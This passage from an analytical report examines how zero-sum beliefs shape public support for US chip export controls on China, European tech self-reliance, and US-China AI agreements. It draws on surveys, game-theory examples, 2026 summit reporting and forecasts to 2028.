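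A later experiment directly tested how relative gains affect support for trade policy. In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, researchers asked 1,733 Americans recruited online about changes to import limits. Support for lifting limits on Chinese goods, which would benefit both countries, fell by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when respondents learned that Chinese citizens would gain more than Americans. Support for imposing limits also fell, by 0.57 points, when they learned that Chinese citizens would lose more than Americans gained. Respondents didn't want China to gain more than the United States, but many also disliked gaining at the expense of ordinary Chinese people.

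Mutz and Lee (2020), in *How Much is One American Worth*, compared the United States with Canada, where people are less competitive, and found that competitive attitudes strengthened people's tendency to favour their own country in trade.

None of these experiments was about AI, but they suggest that people who see trade as zero-sum would be the most eager to keep chips from China. They also suggest that support might weaken if a poll described how this would hurt Chinese patients or students. Polls on chip exports usually mention only "China" or America's "enemies".

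### What Americans think about the race and the chips

A question about an AI "race" implies a winner and a loser. The table compares questions from four surveys. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center (2026) come from research organisations that do not campaign on chips. American Compass' *AI and China Survey* (2026) is by a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China, and AIPI's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) is by an advocacy group.

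| Survey | Question in brief | Answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of the US being the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10 | 6 or more: 72 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of the US being "the world's leader" in developing AI | Extremely or very: 43; somewhat: 34; not too or not at all: 22 |
| American Compass, May 2026 | Importance of "winning the AI race" | Very: 32; somewhat: 18; not important: 10; not a race: 25; not sure: 15 |
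| American Compass, May 2026 | Selling AI chips to China | Ban all: 58; sell only less advanced: 33; sell the most advanced: 9 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | "Restricting sales when needed to protect U.S. national security", or helping companies sell more | Restrict: 64; sell: 25 |

The RAND and Pew results are closer than they look. Pew's figure is 77 percent if it includes people who said leadership was "somewhat" important, so the two surveys don't show that Americans have lost interest in leading.

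Only American Compass let respondents reject the idea that AI is a race. A quarter of respondents, and 35 percent of Democrats, chose the answer "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress". In the other surveys, some people with that view probably said that leadership was at least somewhat important.

The wording of AIPI's question favours restriction, because few voters would reject a measure described as "needed" for national security. American Compass gave arguments on both sides, though its introduction said the United States was far ahead in chips. Even allowing for the sponsors' interests, opposition to selling China the best chips is probably widespread, since only 9 percent favoured sales when the question included the case for them.

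American Compass also asked the 91 percent who wanted some restriction to choose the most compelling reason. One option, "Anything we sell to China helps them and hurts us," came close to stating a zero-sum belief. It was chosen by 17 percent of those who wanted a full ban and 18 percent of those who would sell older chips, or about 16 percent of the whole sample. Roughly twice as many chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government. The zero-sum argument was therefore not the main one for most respondents, though some who chose another reason may also have believed it, since they could give only one.

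Many Americans who oppose chip sales also want more trade. In the same survey, 59 percent said that 25 years of close economic ties with China had been good for the United States. American Compass classed 39 percent of respondents as strong hawks, who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports. Even among them, 55 percent wanted President Trump to seek more economic cooperation, and 24 percent wanted a harder line. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) describes an NPR poll that found a similar mixture of rivalry and support for trade.

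This combination makes sense if people think of chips as more like weapons than ordinary goods. Seventy percent agreed that the Communist Party controls both China's companies and its military, and that helping one can therefore help the other. Americans were more divided over Chinese ownership of factories in the United States, with 59 percent wanting to prevent such investment and 41 percent to encourage it.

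General zero-sum belief poorly predicts who wants the US to lead in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 56 percent of people aged 65 and over called US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Yet older Americans score lower on the general index of zero-sum belief. Republicans also valued leadership more than Democrats did, by 54 to 34 percent, although Democrats are slightly more zero-sum about trade. Patriotism, memories of the Cold War or trust in the current president could explain these gaps better.

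In a Pew survey, 36 percent of Americans said China was ahead in AI, 12 percent said the United States was, and a third were unsure. In the research described earlier, reassuring Americans that their country was ahead reduced their zero-sum beliefs about China, so believing that China leads may strengthen them. But RAND found that people who knew more about AI were no more worried about China leading in AI than other people were, which suggests that the worry is mostly about China rather than the technology.

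### Self-reliance in Europe and Asia

Most Europeans want to depend less on foreign technology, but support drops when a question mentions costs or limits. According to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*, 82 percent of EU citizens want to reduce dependence on non-EU technologies. In the same EU survey, agreement with switching to a European provider even at a higher price ranged from 76 percent in Denmark to 35 percent in Estonia.

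Two 2026 YouGov surveys of France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland show how much question wording affects support for European providers. In March, about 60 percent said that replacing American digital services with European ones was a good idea, but only 40 percent thought it was realistic, according to *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* (Scott, 2026). In April, YouGov asked people to assume that all providers followed EU rules. In each country, between 52 and 67 percent then said Europeans should be free to choose a provider from anywhere, and no more than 29 percent would allow only EU-based ones (*European Political Monthly Survey Results*, 2026).

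People can want a European alternative to exist without wanting to ban the American one, as one would expect if they want insurance. People who thought America's gain was Europe's loss would have more reason to shut American companies out, even if those companies followed the rules.

Distrust of the American government explains the recent change in mood better than zero-sum belief does. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) found that 73 percent of EU citizens wanted the EU to become more independent of the United States, up from 63 percent in 2024. Over a similar period, the share of Europeans who saw the United States as an ally fell from 22 to 11 percent in polls reported by DW. A general zero-sum outlook rarely changes that quickly. In Britain, *The UK AI Compass* found that people were wary of a few Silicon Valley companies shaping the country's future. It also found that a British label on the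 same AI model would not satisfy them, because they wanted a say in how it worked.

Evidence from Asia is thinner. The British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan and Singapore. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of geopolitical rivalry. Dahlkamp's *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) reports that respondents in much of the world, including important American allies, increasingly saw China as the leader in AI. People in Asia were also far more optimistic about AI than those in the West.

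More than three quarters of all respondents wanted to keep their data in their own country, according to The Next Web (2026). Copying data takes nothing from its owner, so this wish probably reflects a fear of misuse more than a belief that data is a fixed stock.

### Whether the public drives the policy

Public opinion has had little visible influence on export controls. In March 2025, a majority of American voters wanted to limit China's progress in AI, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). The administration still loosened the controls that July and again in December.

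The tightening in November 2026 followed a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over revelations involving an alleged Chinese spy, and the board reappointed him 11 days later. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, counts the new limits among the repercussions. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) describes intense bipartisan scrutiny of the company and of the Commerce Department's enforcement. Nothing suggests that voters changed their minds that month, but their earlier opposition to chip sales may still have mattered because it let members of Congress attack the sales at little political risk.

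Companies' decisions also affect chip exports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026 but has since stopped shipping them despite US approval, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the 25 percent payment applied to all those sales, the US government's share was $600 million, or less than $2 per American. A payment that small is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks selling the chips makes the country less safe.

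Public opinion matters much more for data centres, because residents can block them. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans considered US leadership in AI extremely or very important, and Annenberg found that the same share of Republicans would oppose a new data centre in their area. Similarly, in Australia, Minderoo found broad support for building data centres in the country but more division over having one nearby. These views are not necessarily inconsistent, since a person can want more data centres in the country but not nearby.

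Leaders could respond by presenting the data centres as a sacrifice needed to beat China. President Trump has declared that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". So far, officials seem to find this argument more persuasive than voters do. In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead. Lissner, who met more than 300 Americans in late 2025, found that many accepted that AI added to national power but worried more about what it would do to their families and communities.

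The argument might work better in a crisis, such as a Chinese cyberattack that used a superior AI model. Researchers could test how well it works in normal times by describing the same local data centre to all participants and giving randomly chosen groups different reasons for it, such as lower taxes, new jobs or competition with China. If citing China raised support mainly among people who see trade as zero-sum, leaders would have a reason to encourage that belief.

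### Which parts of the contest are zero-sum

Advanced chips are close to zero-sum within a given year. As with memory chips, supply can't catch up with demand quickly, so if American companies want all of this year's output, each chip that goes to China is one they can't have. Over several years, factories can expand and both countries can have more.

Military advantage is zero-sum while the rivalry lasts, because one side can be stronger only if the other is weaker. If both spend heavily and their relative position doesn't change, the contest is negative-sum.

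Most uses of AI are not zero-sum. A Chinese hospital that uses a model to read scans takes nothing from American patients except some computing time, and researchers everywhere can use a published proof. But the same chips can serve a hospital or an army, so a government that withholds them to deny China the military benefit also gives up some of the shared benefit.

Splitting compute between countries also means that they need more of it in total. Suppose Europe and the United States each need 100 units at their own busiest hour and 40 at the other's. They need 140 units if they share, but 200 if each relies only on its own. Building the extra 60 units so that neither has to trust the other may be sensible, but trusting each other and sharing would cost less.

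### Forecast to the end of 2028

There is a 75 percent chance that at the end of 2028 the United States will still require a licence before Chinese companies can rent at least some of the AI chips whose direct sale it restricts.

The scandal has given both parties a reason to defend the November rule, and most voters would support them. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and can hold hearings if the administration stops enforcing the rule. The main risk is President Trump, who has loosened chip controls before and could trade this rule away in a deal with China. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the tightening came just before he met President Xi. Voters would probably disapprove of such a trade, but they did not stop the earlier loosening.

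If the administration suspended the rule or postponed its deadline of 17 February 2027 as part of an agreement with China, the probability would fall to about 40 percent.

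## Support for international agreements on AI

A country can slow a rival with export controls without the rival's consent, but an international agreement needs that consent, so it has to leave both sides better off than a race would. People who think that one country's gain is always another's loss have a reason to reject such an agreement whatever its terms.

### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries can each race to build AI or hold back, for example by testing every model thoroughly before using it. The table gives the home country's payoff first and the rival's second.

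| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Home country holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Home country races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The home country and its rival each get 1 more by racing, whatever the other does. Without an enforceable agreement, both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An enforceable agreement not to race is therefore worth 2 to each country.

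Some voters also care about relative gains. Let such a voter value each outcome at

own country's payoff − a × rival's payoff

where a is between 0 and 1. A voter with a = 0 ignores how the rival does, and a voter with a = 1 cares only about the gap between the two countries. Mutual restraint is worth 3 − 3a to this voter and mutual racing is worth 1 − a, so the agreement is worth 2(1 − a). That shrinks to nothing as a approaches 1.

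Suppose instead that both sides race and the result is a disaster that leaves each at −10. The agreement is then worth 13(1 − a). A voter with a = 0.8 values it at 2.6, which is more than the original agreement was worth to a voter with no feelings about the rival. A shared danger can therefore outweigh strong rivalry.

If nobody can enforce the agreement, voters also have to guess whether the rival will comply. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose the home country always complies. Signing is better than mutual racing when q is above (1 + 3a)/(3 + a), or above (14a − 10)/(3 + a) if mutual racing ends in disaster.

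| a | Value of an enforceable agreement | Trust needed without enforcement | Value if racing ends in disaster | Trust needed if racing ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 33% | 13 | None |
| 0.5 | 1 | 71% | 6.5 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 89% | 2.6 | 32% |
| 1 | 0 | No amount is enough | 0 | No amount is enough |

"None" means the voter would rather let the rival win than risk the disaster. This assumes a country racing alone would avoid the disaster, which may be too optimistic for AI.

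A false zero-sum belief affects support differently from the preference that a describes. Suppose a voter cares only about the home country but wrongly thinks the total is fixed. If the agreement gives the rival 2 more, this voter will conclude that the home country loses 2, and will see the rival's eagerness to sign as evidence that the agreement is bad for the home country. The preference can at most make an enforceable agreement worthless to the voter, while the false belief can make it look harmful. Better information could correct the belief but would not change the preference.

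### What zero-sum thinkers do when cooperation pays

In *The zero-sum mindset* (2024), Andrews Fearon and Götz report nine studies of more than 10,000 people in Belgium, India, Italy, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The studies measured the mindset with general statements that don't mention money, such as that life is like a tennis game. People who agreed more strongly with these statements cooperated less, even when cooperation would have benefited them.

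The clearest example is a game from Andrews Fearon and colleagues' earlier paper, in which 599 British adults played for tickets in a £100 raffle. Each started with 100 tickets and could send some to another player. The researchers tripled whatever a participant sent, and the other player, actually a computer program, always returned half. Sending 20 tickets therefore brought back 30. With gender held constant, participants whose zero-sum mindset was one standard deviation stronger sent 0.12 standard deviations fewer tickets on average. Participants also finished with about 10 fewer tickets for each extra point on the seven-point mindset scale.

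These participants did not expect the other player to return an unfair share. They were more likely to say that they wanted to win more tickets than the other player, which is closer to a high value of *a* than to distrust.

A second version of the game, with 419 Americans, also showed signs of a mistaken belief about how many tickets the two players could produce together. Each extra point on the zero-sum scale went with an estimate 23 tickets lower. The researchers told one randomly chosen group the true maximum. This group sent more tickets, but the information did not significantly narrow the gap between people with strong and weak zero-sum mindsets. If voters behave similarly, explaining the mutual gains from an AI agreement could raise support without winning over those with the strongest zero-sum mindsets.

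Another study gives weaker evidence. Andrews Fearon and colleagues asked 199 British adults to imagine that their group had received £100. Any money they put into a common pot would grow by half, and their group and another would split the pot equally. The choices of people with a strong zero-sum mindset produced about 10 percent less in total than the choices of people with a weak one. However, contributing the full £100 gave each group £75, which left the participants' own group £25 worse off. Keeping the money was selfish, but in a single round it didn't mean turning down a gain for both groups.

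The Covid-19 pandemic is a closer parallel to a shared danger. Andrews Fearon and Götz measured zero-sum mindset in a group of Americans in July 2019. In March 2020, they asked 337 of them how often in the past 48 hours they had come within six feet of someone from another household, excluding essential contacts. Each extra point on the zero-sum scale was associated with about 1.6 more of these contacts. The average was 3.7, but more than half the respondents reported none and some reported as many as 100, so a few people may account for much of the result. Still, the finding suggests that a common threat doesn't automatically make zero-sum thinkers cooperate.

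In the two games with money, the mindset explains only about 1 to 3 percent of the variation in behaviour. The researchers also measured the mindset rather than assigning it at random, so something else about these people could explain why they cooperated less. It is also uncertain whether the mindset would raise or lower support for an agreement on AI. Andrews Fearon told UBC Psychology's *New research* that a zero-sum view makes some people cut-throat and leads others to avoid competition altogether. People who want to avoid competition might welcome an agreement that ends a race.

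### What people say about AI agreements

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of proposed AI rules. The researchers randomly varied whether the rules aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. On average, respondents chose international rules about 3 percentage points more often than national ones, and this preference was strongest for AI in warfare.

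That average hides weaker support in the United States and China, which is a problem for any agreement between the two leading AI powers. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Concern about relative gains would explain this, since both countries have a strong position to protect, but so would people's greater confidence in their own government's ability to regulate AI.

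Americans don't reject shared control, however. The RAND survey of 2,000 adults that found strong support for American leadership in AI also asked whom respondents would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who named an institution, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. That share overstates support for international control, because a partnership with business could be entirely American.

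Rivalry and fear of AI had different effects on these answers. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, on a ten-point scale, raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14 percent, but did not significantly change the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point of importance given to monitoring AI raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23 percent. This fits the two-country example, in which a greater danger makes an agreement more valuable. But respondents weren't told which countries would belong to the partnership, and many may have pictured allies.

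Support for a specific ban is higher. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 74 percent of Americans wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the argument that limits could give enemies the upper hand. So at least a third of respondents found that argument convincing and still wanted the treaty.

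In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a political advocacy project, 74 percent of Americans and 66 percent of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI. They might still support an agreement. Someone who gives China a 40 percent chance of complying would probably say they don't trust it, but in the example that chance is high enough for a voter who ignores relative gains to support an agreement.

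People may also be too pessimistic about the other side. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025), a set of 12 studies with 2,615 participants, found that people consistently overestimate how zero-sum others' beliefs are. If Americans and Chinese misjudge each other this way, both publics would expect more cheating than they should. The abstract doesn't mention foreign governments, though, and a government may well think in more zero-sum terms than its citizens do.

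Many Americans say they would accept some restraint on AI without an international agreement. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development. That question did not mention other countries, but most voters in Swartz's poll gave a similar answer to a question that did mention losing the lead to China. Some of them may doubt that safety rules would make America lose its lead.

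None of these surveys varied whether the other side would comply. An experiment could describe the same AI agreement to everyone and tell randomly chosen groups that inspectors could verify China's compliance, that they could not, or that China had already broken a similar promise. If zero-sum thinkers still opposed the agreement when inspections were reliable, they would be objecting to China's gain rather than the risk of cheating. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) is a possible starting point. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, and measured opposition to lethal autonomy and trust in major powers.

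### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. After the Beijing summit in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). But they signed nothing on the subject (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

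In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

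Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition. The most specific commitment came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and, moments later, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

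The first promise would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an attack. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Part of the promise is not new, since Xi and President Biden affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

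An American account of a summit is also weak evidence of what China agreed to. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) points out that after the May summit, the White House claimed agreement on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity" because both sides claimed stability but meant different things by it.

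The 2026 record shows that rivalry doesn't rule out every agreement. The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over chips as unresolved. But the incident channel doesn't require either country to give up any capability, and it lowers a shared risk without helping either side catch up, so even a voter who cares a great deal about relative gains can support it. The year's talks are therefore weak evidence about whether the two countries could agree to hold back.

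Talks among many countries have not produced binding limits either. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, but they still disagree about whether any rules should be legally binding. The United States has preferred nonbinding commitments, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

### Arms control as a precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union saw much of the Cold War as zero-sum but still agreed to limit their weapons. They set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. On that timetable, the AI incident channel would be an early step, and limits on AI would follow perhaps a decade later.

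Inspections mattered a great deal. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had none, and the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret weapons programme. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty included inspections, but the United States still left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

Like biological weapons, AI is harder to monitor than missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but a copy of an AI model fits on a few hard drives. Inspectors could watch the largest data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But a government could spread its chips across many smaller sites. Restricted chips have reached China despite export controls, which shows how hard they are to track.

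Unequal starting positions also make AI harder to limit by agreement than nuclear weapons were. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2. A freeze would preserve America's lead, while an equal ceiling of 10 would let China catch up. Both would reduce the danger from an unlimited race, but Americans who care about relative gains would prefer the freeze, and Chinese people who care about them would prefer the equal ceiling. By the 1970s, American and Soviet nuclear forces were similar enough that both countries could accept roughly equal limits.

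### Sharing the benefits

Some proposals would go beyond safety limits and share AI's benefits with poorer countries, for example by giving them computing power, access to models or part of the revenue. Zero-sum attitudes should be a bigger obstacle to these proposals than to safety limits. Suppose the United States spends 1 unit on AI services that are worth 5 to a poorer country. Under the earlier formula, an American voter values this at −1 − 5a. The value is −1 for a voter who ignores other countries' gains (a = 0), and for voters with a above 0 it falls further as the poorer country gains more. In the same model, the value of an enforceable safety agreement never falls below zero.

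A voter would support the programme only if they valued a gain of 1 abroad at least a fifth as much as a gain of 1 at home. Mutz and Kim's trade experiment suggests that many Americans value foreign gains less than that, since few would give up one American job to create 1,000 abroad. Balietti and Marino-Fages's British experiment had mixed results on giving and redistribution abroad. Neither study was about AI.

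Polls on AI treaties and oversight don't measure whether people would pay for anyone else's access to useful AI systems, because a person can want limits on dangerous systems and still refuse to pay for that access. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether AI would increase or decrease inequality between countries, but people who expect more inequality may not be willing to pay to reduce it.

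Rivalry with China could make Americans more generous. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Few Americans see those countries as rivals, so a voter's a might be high towards China and zero towards Kenya. If China would otherwise supply Kenya's AI systems, that voter could support American aid to Kenya to deny China influence there. The aid would then depend on the rivalry, and would probably go to countries that China was courting rather than to those that needed it most.

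### Forecast to the end of 2028

There is a 5 percent chance that by the end of 2028 the United States and China will have a written agreement in force that limits the development or military use of AI and lets each side check the other's compliance. A joint statement, a hotline or an unverifiable promise would not count.

Most Americans want strict safety rules, and a large majority supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so public opinion is not the main obstacle to international agreements. The three summits in 2026 produced an incident channel and general promises, but negotiators would still have to settle what to count and whom to let into data centres. A formal treaty would also need two thirds of the votes in the Senate, where distrust of China would give opponents an easy argument. The UN talks are unlikely to meet the forecast's terms, because governments still disagree about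 whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and another general promise there would not change the forecast. If the two governments published a draft with specific limits and inspection rules before the end of 2027, the probability would rise to about 25 percent.
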